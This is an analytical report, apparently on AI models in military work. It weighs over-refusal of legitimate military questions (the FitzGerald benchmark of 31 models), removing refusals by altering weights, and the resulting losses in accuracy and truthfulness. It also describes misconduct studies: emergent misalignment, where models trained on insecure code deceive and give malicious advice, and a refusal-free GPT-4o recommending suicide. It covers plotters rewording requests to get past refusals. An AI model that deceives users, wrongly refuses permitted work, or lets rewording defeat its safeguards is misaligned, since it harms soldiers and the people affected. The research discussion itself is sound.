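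A model that calls an order illegal might still draft it when asked. Wilkins does not mention anyone testing this by asking the model to write the order for the second missile. The model's opinion could still be useful, because a pilot with doubts could show it to a lawyer, and a commander who had read it could hardly claim later that he hadn't known.

### False facts and real responsibility

The chatbot's task was easy because the user told it that the men were survivors clinging to wreckage. In a real operation, the model may have the wrong facts. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) discusses a strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran, in which AI systems reportedly played a role, and argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence behind it. If that intelligence described the school as a military site,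 a law-following model would have had no reason to refuse. Supporters can fairly reply that soldiers, too, have to refuse only plainly illegal orders, but a model held to that standard would do little to prevent honest mistakes like this one.

Users can also lie to a model. If the man on Reddit had written that the two survivors were climbing back aboard to fetch weapons, he might well have got a different answer. A pilot could at least check such a claim by looking at the water. Davidson and colleagues expect AI systems to have less context than people and to be easier to fool. They add that a plotter could use another AI system to search for a legal loophole that no human soldier would take seriously. The plotter could also try a hundred versions of an order on a model until one worked, whereas a lieutenant would probably tell someone after the second or third. Records of those attempts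 would help only if somebody outside the plot read them.

Many officers would say that commanders, not the model, should judge whether an order is legal. ABC 17 News explains that commanders are responsible for minimizing civilian casualties whatever technology they use, and that judge advocates, who are military lawyers, advise them. A model that sometimes refuses could weaken this arrangement, because an officer might take its help as a sign that his plan is legal. But armies have never thought that a commander's responsibility removes a soldier's duty to disobey unlawful orders. Responsibility is also less clear once AI is involved. In *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) ask who is criminally liable when AI leads people into a targeting mistake, and consider candidates from the programmer to the commander's superiors.

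The most serious practical objection is that wrong refusals can get people killed. A platoon under fire from a mosque can sometimes lawfully shoot back. If training has made the model refuse to help with any attack on a mosque, the platoon loses that help when it is most needed.

### Nine right refusals and two thousand wrong ones

Wrong refusals could far outnumber right ones if few requests are unlawful. Suppose officers send a model 100,000 requests, of which 10 are unlawful, and the model refuses 90 percent of the unlawful requests and 2 percent of the lawful ones. It would rightly refuse 9 requests and wrongly refuse about 2,000.

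The model in this example is quite accurate, but only about one in 220 of its refusals is correct because almost all the requests it receives are lawful. Officers would soon regard refusals as a malfunction and look for ways around them.

Whether the refusals are worth having depends on how much harm each wrong one does. The model makes about 222 wrong refusals for every right one. If each wrong refusal wastes ten minutes, stopping one unlawful request takes about 37 hours of officers' time, which most people would gladly accept to prevent a massacre. If one wrong refusal in 500 leads to a death, the model causes four deaths while refusing nine unlawful requests, and the choice is much harder. The model may also stop fewer than nine, because people with criminal plans have the most reason to disguise them. If five of the nine get their answer by rewording the request, the model stops only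 four but still refuses 2,000 lawful requests.

### Sending the request to a lawyer

If the same model flags those requests to a military lawyer instead of refusing them, the nine unlawful requests reach someone who can ask what the target is and who is inside. The 2,000 officers with lawful requests get a short check. At ten minutes per check, the lawyers need about 335 hours, or a little over eight weeks of one person's work. That is manageable if the headquarters sends 100,000 requests in a month, but it would need more than forty lawyers on duty if it sent that many in a day.

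Johns and colleagues propose answer checks that would work similarly. But O'Keefe and colleagues warn that consulting a lawyer over every legal question would make agents far less efficient.

The headquarters would also have to decide whether the officer gets his answer before or after the lawyer's check. For a plan to be carried out next week, the model can answer at once and the lawyer can read the exchange that afternoon. For a strike ten minutes away, waiting for the lawyer may amount to a refusal, while checking afterwards may only produce evidence for a trial. Flagging is therefore much better suited to planning than to combat. Even in planning, a lawyer who has cleared 200 harmless requests may read the next one less carefully.

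Flagging is also a poor defence against a coup, because the lawyer may answer to the person who gave the order. A president who secretly orders a murder will not want a lawyer to review it, and may be able to choose one who will approve it, so the model itself has to refuse orders like that.

A developer could combine refusing and flagging. Suppose the model refuses only requests that would be illegal whatever the facts, and that these make up 4 of the 10 unlawful ones. If it also wrongly refuses one lawful request in 10,000, it makes about 10 wrong refusals instead of 2,000. It flags the other doubtful requests, including 5 of the remaining 6 unlawful ones. This is close to what armies ask of a soldier, who must refuse an order to shoot prisoners and can ask a lawyer about a doubtful target. Training a model to refuse so narrowly may be difficult, however, because an order to kill prisoners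 uses many of the same words as a question about how to guard them.

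## How often commercial models refuse military questions

The case for removing inherited refusals depends on how much legitimate work they block. In the most detailed test, published in March 2026, FitzGerald and colleagues put questions by US Army veterans to 31 public models. The median model answered 28.5 percent of the questions, and only three models answered more than half. The veterans picked questions that a model was likely to refuse, so soldiers would meet far fewer refusals in everyday use.

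### The questions and the scoring

The researchers wanted questions that soldiers ask fairly often. The main writer had spent 20 years in the Special Forces. He and his colleagues wrote 221 questions covering a range of tasks, ranks and levels of experience, without help from AI.

Because a set of 221 questions is small, the researchers also had models generate two larger sets. For the first, they gave gpt-oss-120b, a larger relative of gpt-oss-20b, a list of 62 military topics ranging from nuclear strategy to recruitment, and kept 1,047 of the questions it wrote. For the second, models from Meta, Google and Microsoft wrote variations on the veterans' questions and graded one another's work, and the researchers kept the best 1,500.

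The set of 1,047 questions is poor evidence about legitimate work. FitzGerald and colleagues describe the questions as legitimate, but they instructed gpt-oss-120b to write requests that an aligned assistant should refuse and that "clearly seek disallowed assistance", such as classified details. A model that declines to reveal classified details is arguably behaving well. The researchers filtered out requests for illegal activities, but they admit that many remaining questions are unrealistic or contain invented terms. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answered 6.4 percent of this set, compared with 39.2 percent of the veterans' questions.

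Each reply goes into one of five categories: an answer, a refusal, a deflection, a statement that the model lacks the information, or a blank. Software first searches the reply for about 60 marker phrases. Some are obvious, such as "I can't" and "my guidelines", but others are common words such as "safe", "legal" and "never". A reply without any marker counts as an answer. If it has one, a second model, called the judge, reads the reply and chooses the category. The broad list does little harm as long as the judge can classify a helpful reply containing one of these words as an answer.

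The table gives the percentage results on the veterans' questions for some of the public models and two of EdgeRunner AI's own. It leaves out replies in which a model said it lacked the information, which never exceeded 0.8 percent.

| Model | Developer | Answered | Refused | Deflected | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 66.7 | 25.8 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| EdgeRunner Medium | EdgeRunner AI | 63.7 | 33.8 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
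| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | xAI | 58.1 | 41.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 46.6 | 33.5 | 6.5 | 12.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 39.2 | 45.1 | 12.8 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 38.0 | 60.3 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | xAI | 16.6 | 83.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 4.2 | 95.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| EdgeRunner 20B | EdgeRunner AI | 3.0 | 96.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
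| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 3.0 | 97.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | OpenAI | 1.5 | 97.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The results depend heavily on the vendor. None of OpenAI's six models answered more than 12.5 percent of the questions, and none of Amazon's four answered more than 5 percent. Google's six models all answered between 38 and 48 percent, although they ranged from a small open-weight model to Gemini 2.5 Pro. A newer model was not necessarily more willing, since GPT-5.2 answered 4.2 percent and the older GPT-4.1 answered 12.5 percent. A buyer who was tired of refusals would therefore have gained more by changing vendors than by waiting for OpenAI's next release. (The public model that answered most often comes from a Chinese company, so American forces are unlikely to adopt it.)

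xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast answered 58.1 percent of the questions when it replied directly but only 16.6 percent when it reasoned first. Perhaps reasoning gives the model more opportunity to flag something in a question as objectionable, but FitzGerald and colleagues do not investigate the cause. The gap matters for military users because they would probably turn reasoning on for difficult questions.

Models also differ in how they fail to answer. gpt-oss-20b refuses outright, while Claude Opus 4.5 deflects about once for every three or four refusals. A deflection may waste more of an officer's time than a refusal, because he has to read to the end to find out that it doesn't answer his question.

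### How fine-tuned models inherit refusals

EdgeRunner 20B, a military version of gpt-oss-20b, answered about as few questions as the original in all three sets. Both models answered 3.0 percent of the veterans' questions and 4.3 percent of the 1,047 generated ones. On the 1,500 variations, EdgeRunner 20B answered 22.1 percent and gpt-oss-20b answered 20.7 percent.

This is striking because the model was trained on so much military material. According to the 2025 paper by FitzGerald and colleagues, the training data consisted of 1.6 million records, mostly questions and answers that other models had written from military documents. Presumably almost none of those answers were refusals, so one might have expected the training to teach the model to answer military questions.

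EdgeRunner AI's training method probably explains much of the result. The researchers wanted to add knowledge without damaging the model's existing abilities, and after more than 40 full training runs they found that very small adjustments to the weights worked best. Such small changes are also likely to leave the model's refusals intact. Heavier training, or training on examples chosen to reduce refusals, could have a different effect, and the 2026 paper cites earlier research in which fine-tuning overrode a model's safety training. The comparison also covers only one pair of models.

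The 61-point gap between EdgeRunner 20B and the Mistral-based EdgeRunner Medium also fits the idea that models inherit refusal behavior from their base models, but this is unproven without a score for the original Mistral model.

A civilian study found a pattern resembling the one among OpenAI's and Google's models in the military test. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models and found that refusal behavior varied less within a family of models than between families. On a set of statements about social groups, Meta's Llama models refused 6.6 percent of the harmless prompts in an early generation and 8.6 percent in a later one, while the refusal rate of the Qwen models from China stayed low throughout. The paper attributes such differences mainly to the training that turns a predictor into an assistant. However, it compared only a few generations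 of each family, and the difference in refusals between families fell just short of statistical significance.

### What lifting the filters could achieve

Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 46.6 percent of the veterans' questions and gave blank replies to another 12.8 percent, probably because of a filter. If Anthropic removed the filter and the model then answered all of the questions it had left blank, its answer rate would rise to 59.4 percent.

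The real gain would almost certainly be smaller. Sonnet answered the question in about 53 percent of the replies it produced. If it answered the blocked questions at the same rate, its overall rate would rise only to that level. Even that estimate may be too high, because a filter probably catches the most alarming questions, which the model would be more likely to refuse.

Filters seem to matter much less for other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned blanks for 0.5 percent of the questions and refused 60.3 percent in writing. Based on these figures, Google's promise to adjust its filters would hardly help an officer who asked questions like the veterans'. Google's filters may have a larger effect than the figures show if some of them return a written refusal instead of a blank.

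### How far to trust the percentages

A score based on 221 questions is uncertain even if the scoring is perfect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 46.6 percent, with a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points (the square root of 0.466 × 0.534 ÷ 221). The 95 percent margin is roughly twice that, so a different set of 221 similar questions could easily have produced a score anywhere from 40 to 53 percent. Sonnet's score is therefore no real evidence that it is more reluctant than Google's Gemma 3 27B, which answered 48.4 percent. The gap between Sonnet and GPT-5.2 is far too large to be due to chance.

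The researchers evidently put each of the 221 questions to the models more than once, because a single question makes up 0.45 percent of the set and some models have a rate of 0.2 percent in certain categories. Repetition evens out variation in a model's answers to the same question, but the score still depends on which questions the veterans happened to write.

The margin also does not account for the much larger effect of how the veterans chose their questions. Suppose that a model refuses 95 percent of questions like theirs and answers all others. If one in 100 questions from an ordinary headquarters is of this kind, the model would refuse about one question in 105. In a special forces unit where one question in five is of this kind, it would refuse 19 percent of all questions. FitzGerald and colleagues say that soldiers commonly ask such questions, but do not estimate how often.

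The test's own results suggest that refusal rates depend on the choice of questions. All 31 public models answered a larger share of the 1,500 variations than of the veterans' originals, and the median answer rate nearly doubled, to 55.6 percent. The rate for Command R+, from the Canadian company Cohere, rose from 17.5 to 69.3 percent. The models that wrote the variations were supposed to keep the topic and style, but they may have toned down whatever made the originals alarming. The two sets rank the models in much the same order, with a correlation above 0.9, so the test is a better guide to which models refuse more than to how often any of them refuses.

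The scoring probably makes the models look slightly more helpful than they are. Suppose a sergeant asks how insurgents hide roadside bombs, and the model replies, "Insurgents adapt their methods to the terrain and the materials they can find." The reply is useless to him, but it counts as an answer because it contains no marker phrase. The test also has no category for a reply that answers part of a question and declines the rest.

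FitzGerald and colleagues checked whether the choice of judge affected the results, and found that three judge models agreed with one another on 98.6 to 99.4 percent of the replies they read. That is reassuring about the refusals, which are mostly easy to recognize. But the models can all make the same mistake, and the researchers say they still want to compare the models' decisions with people's. None of the judges could correct the score of an evasive reply that the search for markers had already passed.

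EdgeRunner AI released the unrealistic question set but keeps the veterans' set private for national security reasons. Members of the US military and civil servants may ask to audit the private set, but other readers have to trust that every question is legitimate. Keeping the set private does make vendors less likely to train their models on the questions.

EdgeRunner AI also sells products meant to solve this problem. Defense One reported in April 2026, the month after the paper, that the company had released WarClaw, an AI agent tool for military work. Its EdgeRunner Medium model did better in the test than every public model except DeepSeek R1, but the researchers also published a very low score for another of the company's products, EdgeRunner 20B, when they could have left that score out. The company's commercial interest is a good reason to want an independent repeat of the test, but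 there is no sign that the company invented the problem.

### Later measurements

Vendors have replaced most of the models in the test, and there appear to be no public results for their successors on the veterans' questions. The test also covered commercial models available through ordinary developer services. It took place before the military versions of ChatGPT and Grok were added to GenAI.mil at the end of August (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), and those versions may behave differently.

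Refusal rates were very different on the military law exam that Johns and colleagues presented in May 2026. GPT-5 Mini, an OpenAI model that refused 94.7 percent of the veterans' questions, refused none of the 519 on the exam. DeepSeek R1, which answered more of the veterans' questions than any other public model, had the second-highest refusal rate on the exam, at 1.3 percent.

The exam avoided violent content, so it was much less likely to provoke refusals. Johns and colleagues also counted a reply as a refusal if it did not clearly choose one of the three answers, so a few of DeepSeek R1's seven refusals may have been formatting mistakes. Ordinary military vocabulary sometimes seemed to cause refusals. Two older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, refused questions about when troops may fire that contained terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent". A Qwen model refused questions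 about the law of neutrality, perhaps because they touched on borders and sovereignty.

The two tests' results are compatible. A model that refuses almost every question like the ones the veterans wrote will still nearly always answer a lawyer who asks about the rules for opening fire.

The Vals AI tests are more recent and concern a task closer to combat. About half of the commercial models identified military targets straight away. This result is a share of models rather than of questions, so it cannot show whether refusals have become more or less common since March. It does suggest that some commercial models still refused military work in late 2026.

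### Civilian tests of excessive refusal

Researchers measured unnecessary refusals, which they call over-refusal, among civilian users for some time before anyone measured them among soldiers. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program written in Python. A model that has learned to avoid requests containing the word "kill" may refuse to answer.

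*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) lists the main tests of over-refusal. XSTest pairs harmless questions with dangerous ones that look similar, and OR-Bench contains harmless requests that sound risky. FalseReject, a larger collection, adds step-by-step reasoning about why such requests are acceptable.

Refusal rates on these tests are mostly lower than on the veterans' questions. Al Hasan and Biswas found that their 21 models refused between 0.26 and 40.7 percent of OR-Bench's harmless prompts. All but two of the 31 public models in the military test refused more than 40.7 percent of the veterans' questions. The comparison is only rough because the two studies tested mostly different models, and the civilian study included none of the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

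Civilian refusal rates also vary with the questions chosen. In *UpSafe°C* (2025), a paper on controlling how cautious a model is, the same unmodified model flatly refused 26.2 percent of a deliberately hard selection from OR-Bench but only 2.9 percent of another set of harmless prompts. The higher figure doesn't show how often the model refuses ordinary requests, and refusal rates on the veterans' questions may likewise not show how often models refuse military questions in general.

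*UpSafe°C* also counts partial refusals separately. On the hard selection, the typical partial refusal was about 2,200 characters, not much shorter than a full answer, while the typical flat refusal was 48. Some of those long replies may well have been useful, and a military test that recorded them separately would better measure how much work was blocked.

The question about the Python process in the civilian tests is harmless whoever asks it, so refusing it is a mistake that the developer can correct for everyone. But a model that refuses a question about roadside bombs in the military test may be doing what its developer intended for the public. If so, a high refusal rate on the veterans' questions suggests that the model is being used in the wrong setting, not that its developer trained it badly.

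Al Hasan and Biswas also found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it gave harmful replies to dangerous ones. Airavata, an Indian model, had the highest refusal rate on OR-Bench, at 40.7 percent, yet still gave harmful replies to 11.7 percent of the dangerous prompts. Qwen 2.5 7B refused only 0.8 percent of the harmless prompts and gave harmful replies to 0.16 percent of the dangerous ones. So a model can refuse less without becoming more harmful, at least on civilian subjects. These results don't show whether a developer can achieve this by removing refusals from a finished model.

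The closest civilian parallel to military work comes from computer security. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 real examples from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where the people making requests had permission to defend the systems. Models refused requests containing security-related keywords 2.72 times as often as neutral requests with the same meaning. They refused 43.8 percent of requests about hardening a system (closing its weaknesses before an attacker can use them) and 34.3 percent of requests about analysing malicious software.

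These requests are in one respect better evidence than the veterans' questions, because people made them to do their jobs, not to provoke a refusal. The two figures cover the categories with the highest refusal rates, so the overall rate was lower. But they show that refusals can block a good deal of legitimate work in a field where armed forces also operate. Campbell and colleagues add that the problem is worse for autonomous agents, which cannot rephrase a request or try again as a person would.

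### Reports from users

DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025) collected reactions from service members and officials a little over a week after the platform opened with Google's Gemini. Nobody in the article mentioned a refusal, though one would expect soldiers to complain if refusals blocked much of the military's everyday work. They did complain about privacy, wrong answers and the lack of training. A defence official objected that the system drew on saved web pages by default, which he considered "catastrophic for accuracy", and a reservist found that his training plans lacked the proper military terms.

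This may be because most of them used it for office work. They described using it for emails, memos, performance reviews and award recommendations. An infantry corporal had written his company's standard procedures with the model's help and received a lot of praise for it. A model with strict civilian training would have little reason to refuse any of this.

The Air Force had a similar experience with NIPRGPT, its earlier chatbot. An official told TechTarget that the Air Force had expected some people to ask how to make something destructive, but he said that "people are just trying to get time back."

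These reports are weak evidence about combat and intelligence work. DefenseScoop spoke to a small number of people about an unclassified platform that most had used for no more than a few days. People who plan strikes or study bomb-making are less likely to talk to reporters, and a user who gets a refusal may reword the question and forget about it. The main complaint about refusals in combat and intelligence work is still the one Dan Tadross of Scale AI, who had a product to sell, made in 2024 about war planning.

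The two kinds of evidence are consistent if refusals are rare in office work and common in a few specialized jobs. A model that refuses less would then help a small number of planners, analysts and bomb-disposal teams a lot, but make little difference to most of the three million people with access to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon could test this by counting refusals by type of work in GenAI.mil's records and on its classified networks, but it does not appear to have published such a count.

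## What removing refusals does to accuracy and conduct

If a model keeps refusing a bomb-disposal team's questions, the team would gain a great deal from a version that answers them, as long as the change doesn't make the model worse at everything else. FitzGerald and colleagues tested this on EdgeRunner 20B, their military version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They altered the finished model's weights to suppress refusals, making 24 versions that ranged from barely to heavily changed. They gave each version the veterans' questions, ten tests of military knowledge and seven general tests.

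### The cost of a higher answer rate

A moderate alteration raised the answer rate on the veterans' questions from 3.0 to 69.5 percent, slightly above the best public model, and lowered scores on the military tests by an average of 2.0 percent. A stronger alteration produced the highest answer rate, 93.1 percent, but lowered the test scores by an average of 14.3 percent.

The table shows five of the altered versions, from the least changed to the most. The answer rate is the percentage of the veterans' questions that the model answered. The other columns give the percentage change from the unaltered model's score, so a fall of 10 percent would turn a score of 80 into 72.

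| Answer rate | Military average | C-130 aircraft | Cyber | General average | Truthfulness | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29.6 | +0.3 | −3.6 | −0.2 | −0.8 | −6.9 | +1.1 |
| 69.5 | −2.0 | −3.6 | −1.2 | −2.3 | −13.0 | +0.3 |
| 79.6 | −4.8 | −16.2 | −0.5 | −3.0 | −13.9 | +0.6 |
| 93.1 | −14.3 | −24.0 | −4.0 | −5.6 | −17.3 | +0.8 |
| 82.7 | −34.2 | −45.5 | −16.3 | −10.3 | −21.8 | −1.7 |

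The answer rate peaked at 93.1 percent, then fell with further alteration while the losses kept growing. The most heavily altered version answered 82.7 percent of the questions and lost about a third of its military score. FitzGerald and colleagues do not explain why the answer rate fell. Perhaps the alteration damaged the model so badly that some of its replies no longer addressed the question. None of the 24 versions came close to zero refusals.

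The small changes in the table may be due to chance, and some of the larger ones are not very stable either. A version that answered 64.0 percent of the questions lost 8.4 percent on the C-130 test, while a more heavily altered version that answered 69.5 percent lost only 3.6 percent.

The researchers also tested a version of Google's Gemma 3 12B that someone else had altered in a similar way. It answered 95.5 percent of the veterans' questions, up from 41.8 percent, but its scores on the general tests fell by an average of 12.3 percent. Its score fell 27.8 percent on a set of very hard science questions and 18.2 percent on school mathematics. EdgeRunner 20B's score on school mathematics had held up well, so a buyer can't assume that two models will lose the same skills. The altered Gemma had hardly changed by a common measure of drift, and a developer who relied on that measure would have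 missed the damage.

### Losses that an average hides

Suppose the original model correctly answered 80 of 100 questions about the C-130, a military transport aircraft. After a fall of 24 percent, it would get about 61 right, so its errors would nearly double, from 20 to 39. If it had started from the same score on a cyber unit's questions, it would still get about 77 right. Both the cyber unit and a unit that flies the C-130 would read in the sales material that the model had lost 14.3 percent on military tasks. That figure would be too high for the cyber unit and too low for the C-130 unit.

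The average score across subjects is of little use to an aircrew, because correct answers about combat medicine or logistics don't make up for a wrong answer about the crew's own aircraft. The C-130 score is also an average. It counts a question about the aircraft's history the same as one about how much it can safely carry, though only a wrong answer about the load could cause a crash.

The crew would also have trouble noticing the change. FitzGerald and colleagues read cases that the original model got right and a heavily altered one got wrong, and found no clear pattern. The altered model's reasoning was as long as the original's but contained more mistakes.

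The C-130 figure comes from one of the weaker tests. At the 93.1 percent point, the three largest losses were on personnel matters (28.0 percent), the C-130 (24 percent) and vehicle maintenance (20.3 percent), and no military expert had reviewed any of those tests. Losses on tests that experts had written or checked ranged from 4.0 to 15.7 percent. The losses probably do vary by subject, because the reviewed tests also differ a good deal from one another, but an air force should write its own questions before relying on the 24 percent figure.

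Truthfulness fell much earlier than military knowledge. The truthfulness test uses questions that many people get wrong because of popular misconceptions, in subjects such as health, law and politics. A version that answered only 29.6 percent of the veterans' questions had already lost 6.9 percent on this test, while its military average had not fallen at all. This may be because refusing a request and rejecting a false assumption use some of the same mechanisms in the model, though the experiment doesn't test this. The loss matters to intelligence analysts, who may ask a question that contains a rumour and need the model to correct it.

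Removing refusals can also cause damage that general knowledge scores don't reflect. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026), removing refusals from six models left their general knowledge within 2.1 percent of the original, but the models largely lost the ability to distinguish replies they intended from text someone else planted.

### Which units would gain

Whether removing refusals is worth the loss of accuracy depends on how often a unit asks questions that the original model refuses. If the model is right 80 percent of the time when it answers, and the alteration reduces this by the military average, an ordinary headquarters would be slightly worse off. Perhaps one question in 100 there resembles the veterans', so the moderate alteration would add about half a correct answer per 100 questions and lose about one and a half. In a special forces unit where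 one question in five is of that kind, it would add about ten correct answers per 100 questions and lose just over one.

On these assumptions, the moderate version is a net benefit once about 3 in 100 questions are of the refused kind. For the version that answers 93.1 percent, the threshold is about 16 in 100. Both thresholds would be lower if the refused questions were more important than the others, as a question about a live bomb is. They would be higher if the newly released answers were less accurate than the rest, which is unknown because the refusal test counts answers without checking their accuracy.

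A unit could avoid most of the loss by keeping both versions and sending only the refused questions to the altered one. That should be easy in a data centre but is harder on a laptop in the field, where EdgeRunner AI intends its model to run.

### Refusals on other subjects

FitzGerald and colleagues want a military model to keep its protections against harassment, deception and the disclosure of personal information. But removing one kind of refusal tends to weaken others. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues removed refusals on a single subject from two small open-weight models and measured refusals on seven subjects. When they targeted cybersecurity in a Mistral model, its refusal rate on that subject fell from 67 to 6 percent. Its refusal rate on a broader category of dangerous requests, which they had not targeted, also fell,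 from 94 to 64 percent.

The side effects were much larger when Mushtaq and colleagues targeted that broader category. The Mistral model's refusal rate fell from 96.5 to 39.5 percent on a test of religious bias, and from 67 to 10 percent on cybersecurity. They found that the damage tended to spread to subjects that the model represents internally in similar ways, and the broad category overlapped with nearly everything. Military questions about killing people and blowing things up presumably fall into that category.

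The researchers then tried to repair the damage by adding examples of refusals on the other subjects to the training data. One method brought the Mistral model's refusal rate on the bias test back to 96.0 percent, almost its original level, but another raised it only to 56.5 percent. So a developer may be able to keep the protections that FitzGerald and colleagues value, but it has to test for each of them.

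Training on harmless material can weaken a model's safety. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported this for an OpenAI model and a Meta model after training on ordinary collections of instructions and answers. The OpenAI model's safety weakened more for some kinds of harm than for others. *CyberLLMInstruct* (2025) found that training on computer security material made models more knowledgeable but less resistant to attack, although some of that material imitated malicious requests. In contrast, EdgeRunner 20B's military training hardly changed how often it refused the veterans' questions.

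The closest parallel to teaching a model legitimate military answers is an experiment in *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026). It showed that training a model to answer harmless questions it had refused can also make it answer harmful ones, but only if its reluctance was strong and it could not learn to rely on a superficial cue instead. The veterans' questions meet the first condition, because OpenAI's models refused nearly all of them. The second is harder to judge. A model might learn to answer only questions phrased in military language, which would limit the damage, but then anyone who learned that language could get the answers.

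A model that answers too much may be tolerable on a classified network. Its users already have clearances, and explaining how to commit a burglary is not the same as committing one. It would be much worse if the model began to behave badly without being asked.

### Misconduct that nobody asked for

In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without mentioning its flaws. The models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively on subjects unrelated to code. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour in general. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), which summarizes the original work, this did not happen to models trained on secure code or on flawed code that the user had requested for teaching.

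In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) apply the finding to the military, warning that a defence ministry that trained a model to refuse less "could inadvertently produce a model that actively seeks to deceive users" and to sabotage systems. The warning goes well beyond their evidence, because they trained models on insecure code and medical material, not on military answers.

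Their results are more reassuring than their warning. They reproduced the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open-weight models showed it consistently, and both had more than 200 billion weights. The gpt-oss models they tested, from the same family as EdgeRunner 20B's base model, did not show it. In most of the affected models, the effect appeared only after the model had learned nearly all of the task, so stopping training earlier would have prevented it with little loss of task performance. A contractor that adapts a small model therefore faces less risk than a vendor that makes a government version of its largest one.

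Whether the training teaches bad conduct seems to matter most. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained copies of GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. The copies trained on correct answers stayed well behaved. A copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money. The OpenAI researchers think a model learns many characters, including villains, from its initial training text. On this account, training on harmful advice strengthens the characters who would give it, so the model also takes on their other behaviour.

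The intent implied by the training data also matters. Flawed code provided for teaching had little of this effect in the original work, so *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) concludes that the code itself doesn't teach the model to misbehave. If that is right, training a model on accurate answers to a soldier's questions about roadside bombs should do little harm to its character, provided the material makes his lawful purpose clear. Such material teaches the model to act like a competent instructor, who may know a great deal about killing people and still be honest with his students.

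A larger comparison by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, provides some support for this. They trained eight open-weight models on 13 collections of material known to cause misconduct, and measured refusals separately from eight kinds of bad behaviour. For 12 of the collections, they also trained each model on the same questions with good answers, which produced almost no misconduct. However, the explanation remains in dispute, and none of these experiments used accurate, lawful answers about how to attack people. FitzGerald and colleagues tested the altered versions for knowledge, reasoning and the ability to follow instructions, but did not test whether they would deceive or sabotage their users.

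Errors in the training material are probably a more realistic danger than its violence. In the OpenAI experiments, misconduct appeared when a quarter of the health answers were subtly wrong, or when three quarters of the code answers were insecure. A warning sign inside the model appeared when only 5 percent of the answers were bad. Other models generated most of EdgeRunner 20B's training answers from military documents, a process that can introduce a small but steady number of errors. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) adds that misconduct spreads more easily between similar tasks than between similar subjects. Training on bad artillery advice might therefore harm a model's health advice more than its summaries of artillery reports.

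Developers have remedies that don't require restoring the refusals they removed. In the OpenAI experiments, a few hundred correct examples were enough to reverse the misconduct, even when the examples came from a different field. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared five ways to prevent such misconduct and got the best results from mixing carefully chosen general examples into the training.

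### Leaving refusals out from the start

FitzGerald and colleagues propose leaving the unwanted refusals out of training, which would avoid the alteration that damaged EdgeRunner 20B. This would cost far more than altering a finished model, because the developer would have to do all the later stages of training itself. The developer would also need a version of the model from before the safety training, which not every vendor publishes.

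Organisations other than the largest companies can also do training of that depth. *SALUTE* (2026), a project by researchers at two South Korean universities, further trained a model on doctrine and government documents, then applied supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. The model did well on defence questions and remained competitive on general ones. But SALUTE is about defence knowledge, so it isn't evidence that this kind of training prevents refusals.

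The best evidence about models without refusals comes from OpenAI, which keeps some of these models for internal research. To make one version of GPT-4o, the company filtered refusals out of the later training and then rewarded the model for answering every question. The model scored 7 percent on a misconduct test by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, who found that the score came from a few narrow failings rather than general malice. The most disturbing was that it sometimes recommended suicide to vulnerable users who had not mentioned it. Further training on harmless answers written by people made this worse.

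OpenAI had not intended that behaviour or previously known about it. A military model would talk to some soldiers in distress, so its developer would have to look for failings like this and train against them. FitzGerald and colleagues could fairly reply that their proposal allows for such training, since it leaves out only the refusals that obstruct a mission. But safety training may prevent harms that nobody thought to list, and a developer that starts without it will have to discover them one by one.

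OpenAI's experience also casts some doubt on the promise of zero refusals. The company made a similar version of o3-mini, a reasoning model, without safety data, and it still refused in some areas. The researchers do not say why. Perhaps a model can learn to refuse from internet text, which now contains many refusals by chatbots.

### Judging the answer instead of the question

A developer can also keep the safety training but change what it teaches, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary refusal training makes a model judge the user's intent, which it usually can't know. The paper gives the example of two questions about setting off fireworks from a distance. Both ask for the same information, but one sounds slightly more sinister. OpenAI's older model o3 answered the innocent-sounding one in full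 and refused the other.

Safe-completion training scores the model's answer instead. One grader rates how safe the answer is under OpenAI's policy, from 0 to 1, and another rates how helpful it is on the same scale. The model's reward is the product of the two:

reward = helpfulness × safety

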